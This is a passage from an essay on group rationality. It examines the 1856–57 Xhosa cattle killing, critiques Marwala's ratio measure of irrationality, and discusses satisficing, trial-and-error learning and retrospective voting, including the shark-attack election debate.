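The 85 per cent figure is an indirect estimate. Peires compared the number of men in the seven most affected chiefdoms of British Kaffraria in January 1857 with the number in December, by which time most believers had left in search of food. The 16.6 per cent who remained included some believing chiefs and their associates, but some unbelievers may also have left. Peires excluded chiefdoms that had taken in refugees, so the figure for the whole Xhosa people is an extrapolation. He puts the unbelievers in Sandile's chiefdom at 5 to 10 per cent, so a participation rate of 95 per cent is possible there, but it looks too high for the Xhosa as a whole.

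The population figures are easier to reconcile. A fall from 127,000 to 27,000 is a loss of 79 per cent, and Peires writes that by May 1857 about 80 per cent of the Xhosa were dead, or homeless and looking for food. The fall is therefore plausible if it includes everyone who had died or left, but many of those people were still alive. By the end of 1857, more than 29,000 had registered for work in the Cape Colony.

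Later accounts give similar totals. Daily Dispatch's *Disease and dispossession the catalyst behind great cattle killing* (2026) gives about 40,000 deaths and 300,000 to 400,000 cattle slaughtered, and *The Xhosa Cattle Killing and the Politics of Memory* (Ashforth, 1991) refers to tens of thousands of deaths. This agreement is weaker evidence if the accounts share their sources. Peires cites a colonial official's letter for the 400,000 cattle he thinks the Xhosa killed, and a newspaper and a bishop for the deaths. He also says the figures match his own estimates.

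### Whether the belief was unreasonable

Some of what the believers did in the cattle killing made sense without any prophecy, so the historical record supports a more complicated explanation than a plot or irrationality. Colonial writers blamed a plot by the chiefs to start a war, and many Xhosa later blamed a plot by Grey. According to the Daily Dispatch, colonial commentators also treated the killing for decades as proof of African irrationality.

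Lungsickness could kill 80 per cent of a herd or more. Nobody could eat the meat of a diseased animal, and selling its hide was illegal. If a healthy cow is worth 1 when killed now and 4 if it survives the epidemic, a one-in-five chance of survival makes keeping it worth only 0.8, so its owner does better to kill it. Some Xhosa were already killing their cattle for this reason before Nongqawuse spoke. Drought had also damaged the crops, but the Xhosa had no reason to destroy their corn or leave their fields unplanted unless they believed her.

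Peires argues that her prophecy fitted what most Xhosa already believed. They thought the dead remained close to the living and could send disease to punish wrongdoing. Executing supposed witches had not stopped the epidemic, and sacrificing cattle was a familiar way to appease the spirits. Missionaries had also taught them about the resurrection of the dead. Rumours also spread that Russia had beaten Britain in the Crimean War and that its soldiers were dead Xhosa warriors coming to help.

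Most people never met Nongqawuse and had to choose between conflicting reports. Those who did meet her disagreed. Mjuza expected his dead father to return and was ready to believe her, until he visited her and decided she was a fraud. Other visitors, including the king, came away convinced.

The failure in August 1856 gave everyone new evidence. Sarhili explained that people had sold their cattle instead of sacrificing them. After later failures, the prophets blamed the unbelievers, saying the new cattle could not rise until all the old ones were dead. No missed date could disprove that explanation while anyone still owned cattle. A man who had killed his whole herd also had a strong reason to accept it, because rejecting it meant admitting that he had ruined his family for nothing. He was in much the same position as Bénabou's partners, whose losses made bad news harder to face.

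The believers were a mistaken majority from the start. Calling them irrational is much harder to justify for the months before the first failure, when the prophecy agreed with their other beliefs and they had few ways to check it. By February 1857, after repeated failures, the evidence no longer supported the prophecy.

The unbelievers did not necessarily reason better either. Peires finds that wealthy councillors formed the core of their party. In Sandile's chiefdom, at least six of the 28 second-ranking councillors (21 per cent) refused to kill their cattle, compared with 5 to 10 per cent of the people. One leading unbeliever, Soga, had eight wives and sold his corn and meat instead of sharing them as custom required. He had trusted an earlier war-doctor's magic, so he was not sceptical of magic in general. Caplan would expect people to think harder about a belief that could make them lose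 a large herd, but wealthy men may also have doubted the prophecy simply because they didn't want it to be true. Many poorer believers had already lost their cattle and had more to hope for from the prophecy.

Lungsickness explains part of the division. Chief Anta's herds never caught it, and his was the only chiefdom that entirely refused to kill its cattle. Chief Feni held out until April 1857, when the disease reached his own herds, and then began killing them although the prophecy had plainly failed. But the Mfengu, allies of the colony who lived among the Xhosa, nearly all refused, even though they lost up to 90 per cent or more of their cattle to the disease. Peires therefore calls lungsickness a necessary but not sufficient cause.

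Not everyone who killed their cattle believed the prophets. Some people killed theirs because relatives threatened them with spears. A rich councillor named Gxabagxaba said he didn't believe the prophets, but gave in out of obedience to the king. Marwala counts everyone who took part as irrational, which groups people who held the false belief with people who were afraid to act against it.

### Objections to the ratio

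The number of people on each side is a poor measure of their influence. Sarhili's decision affected far more cattle than any ordinary believer's did, and one astrologer with a lithium battery could have more effect than a whole hospital. Marwala could reply that each head of a homestead decided what to do with his own herd, so the share of people who refused roughly measures the share of cattle that survived. That approximation is reasonable, but it ignores differences in wealth. If each unbeliever owned twice as many cattle as each believer, unbelievers who made up 15 per cent of the people would have owned about 26 per cent of the cattle.

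Marwala also doesn't say how high the ratio must be, or what a satisficing outcome would have been for the Xhosa. Suppose that a good-enough outcome means feeding 90 per cent of the people, and that the homesteads that keep planting share their food. If each can feed one and a half homesteads, 60 per cent must plant, a ratio of 1.5. If each can feed ten, 9 per cent is enough, a ratio of about 0.1. The ratio needed therefore depends on how many homesteads each planting homestead can feed.

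The best reply is that 0.05 is too low by any sensible standard. If 5 per cent of the homesteads had to feed 90 per cent of the people, each would have had to feed 18 homesteads, which no Xhosa farmer could have done. Even with the 15 per cent that Peires estimates, each would have had to feed six. The conclusion about this case still holds, but it depends on how much food a homestead could grow, which the ratio alone doesn't show.

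The ratio also doesn't account for how the group decides. If one engineer on a water committee correctly blames the pipes and the other four members blame the river, the ratio is 0.25. The committee chooses wrongly by majority vote, but correctly if it leaves questions of fact to the engineer. Under majority rule, a ratio of 0.67 (two correct members against three mistaken ones) produces the same wrong decision as 0.25, although the decision would be reversed if one mistaken member changed their mind.

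Each Xhosa homestead chose for itself, without a vote, so unbelievers could save some of their cattle if their neighbours didn't kill the animals first. A binding majority vote would have destroyed those herds too. The second step of Marwala's method is to outline the process, so someone using the method could describe the decision rule there. But once they have worked out the outcome the rule produces from everyone's choices, they don't need the ratio.

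People may also label a step irrational only because it turned out badly. Killing an infected herd seems irrational to someone who knows about the famine, but it could be a sensible precaution. Marwala can answer that his tests of logic and information apply before anyone knows the result, and a Xhosa farmer could have asked what evidence supported the prophecy. His third test, which requires a step to be optimal, is harder to defend. If people almost never optimize, even the visit to the cardiologist is probably irrational, and nearly every ratio would be close to zero, including those of societies that function well. The theory needs a weaker test, such as whether a step helps to reach the aspiration level.

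Marwala can measure rationality by a ratio without contradicting his claim that it has no degrees, if he says that each step is wholly rational or wholly irrational and only its influence varies. Even so, an irrational step isn't always harmful. A group can reach a true conclusion from false premises, and the committee that chose phosphate for inconsistent reasons still gave its town enough clean water. The Xhosa case is also doubtful support for the theory, because Marwala chose a disaster whose outcome he knew and didn't compare it with any case in which a high ratio led to success.

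His question about Masindi remains useful. An irrational step is harmless if the step that produces the result still takes place. Climbing a mountain on the astrologer's advice might seriously harm a heart patient, but wearing a charm into the operating theatre would not.

### Learning from results

A group may not need to understand its problem if it can see whether its policy is working. *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by the organization theorists Richard Cyert and James March, describes companies that work this way. A firm compares its results with an aspiration level, keeps its policy if the results reach that level, and looks for another policy if they fall short.

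The water committee could do the same. It blames the river and builds the filter, but tests at the taps still show only 70 homes in 100 below the limit, so it tries something else. When it eventually replaces the pipes, the figure rises to 96 and the committee stops searching, even if most members never work out why that worked.

A false belief can make this search much slower. Cyert and March observed that firms look for solutions close to the symptom and to what they already do, so a committee whose filter has failed may buy a bigger filter. Suppose there are ten possible policies, eight that treat the river and two that deal with the pipes, and only the two pipe policies are good enough. If the committee tried the policies in random order, it would need about 3.7 attempts on average to find a good one. If it tried all the river policies first, it would need nine.

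The committee may also lower its standards before it finds a solution, though comparison with others can limit how far they fall. In Cyert and March's account, a firm's new aspiration level depends on its old one, its own recent results and the results of comparable firms. If the committee starts at 90 and each year moves halfway towards its actual result of 70, its aspiration level falls to 80, then 75, then 72.5, and a minor improvement to 73 would then satisfy it. If it instead gives a weight of 0.4 to its old level, 0.4 to its own result and 0.2 to a neighbouring town's result of 95, its aspiration level never falls below about 78, so 73 is still unsatisfactory and the search continues.

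Results also have to depend on the policy. Suppose a town can switch each year between two chemicals, one good enough and one not. The good one passes its annual test nine times in ten and the bad one twice in ten, and the town switches whenever a test fails. If *g* is the chance of abandoning the good chemical in a given year and *h* the chance of abandoning the bad one, the town uses the good one *h*/(*g* + *h*) of the time in the long run. Here that is 0.8/(0.1 + 0.8), or 89 per cent. If both chemicals passed half the time, it would be 50 per cent, no better than choosing by a coin toss.

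The political scientist Jonathan Bendor and his colleagues Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray applied the same idea to elections in *Satisficing and Selection in Electoral Competition* (2006). They modeled parties that keep their platform when they win and look for another when they lose. If one platform would beat every other in a majority vote, it eventually wins and keeps winning, under mild assumptions about how losers search. The parties don't have to know in advance what voters want.

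This kind of feedback does not correct a mistaken majority. If most voters blame the river, the parties will end up promising a filter. Voters can correct the mistake only if they judge parties by what happens to the tap water. In *A Behavioral Theory of Elections* (2011), by Bendor, Daniel Diermeier, David Siegel and Michael Ting, voters also learn by trial and error. They become more likely to repeat a choice that met their aspiration level and less likely to repeat one that didn't.

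The Xhosa also had feedback, since the prophecy failed each time a predicted date passed. The feedback didn't help, because the prophets blamed each failure on people who had not obeyed, which gave the Xhosa a reason to kill more cattle. Trial and error also works only if a group can undo its trials. A town can stop adding a chemical to its water, but by the time the Xhosa gave up on the prophecy, most of their herds were dead.

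### Blind retrospective voting

Retrospective voters judge a government by how things have gone. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that they often do this blindly, punishing a government for events it could not control. Their best-known example is from the summer of 1916, when sharks killed four people off the New Jersey coast and holidaymakers stayed away. *Statistics as If Politics Mattered* (Achen and Bartels 2018) reports that resorts were three-quarters empty at the height of the season. That November, President Woodrow Wilson's share of the vote fell by about 3 percentage points in four shore counties, compared with the rest of the state.

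Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, looked for the same effect after all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. On average, the president's party lost about half a percentage point in the county where an attack happened, too little to distinguish from chance. Fowler and Hall then compared coastal and inland counties in nearly 600 cases where no shark attack had occurred. The difference was as large as in New Jersey in 32 per cent of these cases and statistically significant in 27 per cent, although chance alone should produce a significant difference in only about 5 per cent.

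Achen and Bartels reply that they never expected an ordinary shark attack to affect an election. The 1916 attacks caused heavy business losses, and people explicitly blamed Wilson for failing to deal with them. They also say that the coastal differences have well-known causes, such as the contrast between New York City and the rest of New York State, and that Fowler and Hall name no such cause for the Jersey Shore. The two sides also disagree about which counties to include and about the boundaries of the beach towns.

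The reply about ordinary attacks is fair, since an average over 97 of them is little evidence of the effect of an unusual one. The reply about coastal counties is weaker. If those counties often swing differently from inland ones for other reasons, a 3-point difference in four neighbouring counties is poor evidence that shark attacks caused it, even if nobody has found another explanation.

Achen and Bartels have a stronger argument, which is that researchers should measure the share of elections that irrelevant events influence, rather than the share of irrelevant events that influence an election. The two can be very different. If 20 such events happen before each election and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of affecting the vote, nearly all the events will have no effect, but about 64 per cent of elections will be affected by at least one.

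The wider evidence is mixed. Achen and Bartels also studied droughts and wet spells throughout the twentieth century and concluded that voters punish the party in power for them most of the time. *Irrelevant Events and Voting Behavior* repeated that study in 2023, along with one on tornadoes and one on college football, and found that each held up well in some respects and badly in others. Müller and Kneafsey (2023), in *Evidence for the irrelevance of irrelevant events*, compared Irish election results since 1922 with the results of Gaelic football and hurling matches. They found no link between the matches and support for incumbents, although people in Ireland care deeply about both sports.

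Even a clear effect would not prove that voters are irrational. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) argues that events outside a government's control can change what voters are able to learn about it. Suppose voters think a mayor has a 60 per cent chance of being competent and a challenger has a 50 per cent chance, so they would normally re-elect the mayor. A competent mayor handles floods well 80 per cent of the time and an incompetent one 30 per cent. If this mayor handles a flood badly, the probability that he or she is competent falls to 30 per cent, and voters should choose the challenger. Voters who don't blame mayors for floods would therefore still vote out mayors like this one after 40 per cent of floods, and never in years without one.

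Blind voting can still do some good if results depend partly on who governs. Suppose the better of two parties meets voters' aspiration level in 60 per cent of its terms and the worse one in 40 per cent, with luck accounting for the rest, and that voters change the government whenever they are dissatisfied. The better party will then govern 60 per cent of the time, by the same formula as for the two chemicals. That is better than chance but far below the 89 per cent that the town achieved with its annual tests. Voters who can't separate luck from skill would therefore do better to judge a local government by the lead in their water than by the state of the economy, because the government has much more control over the lead.
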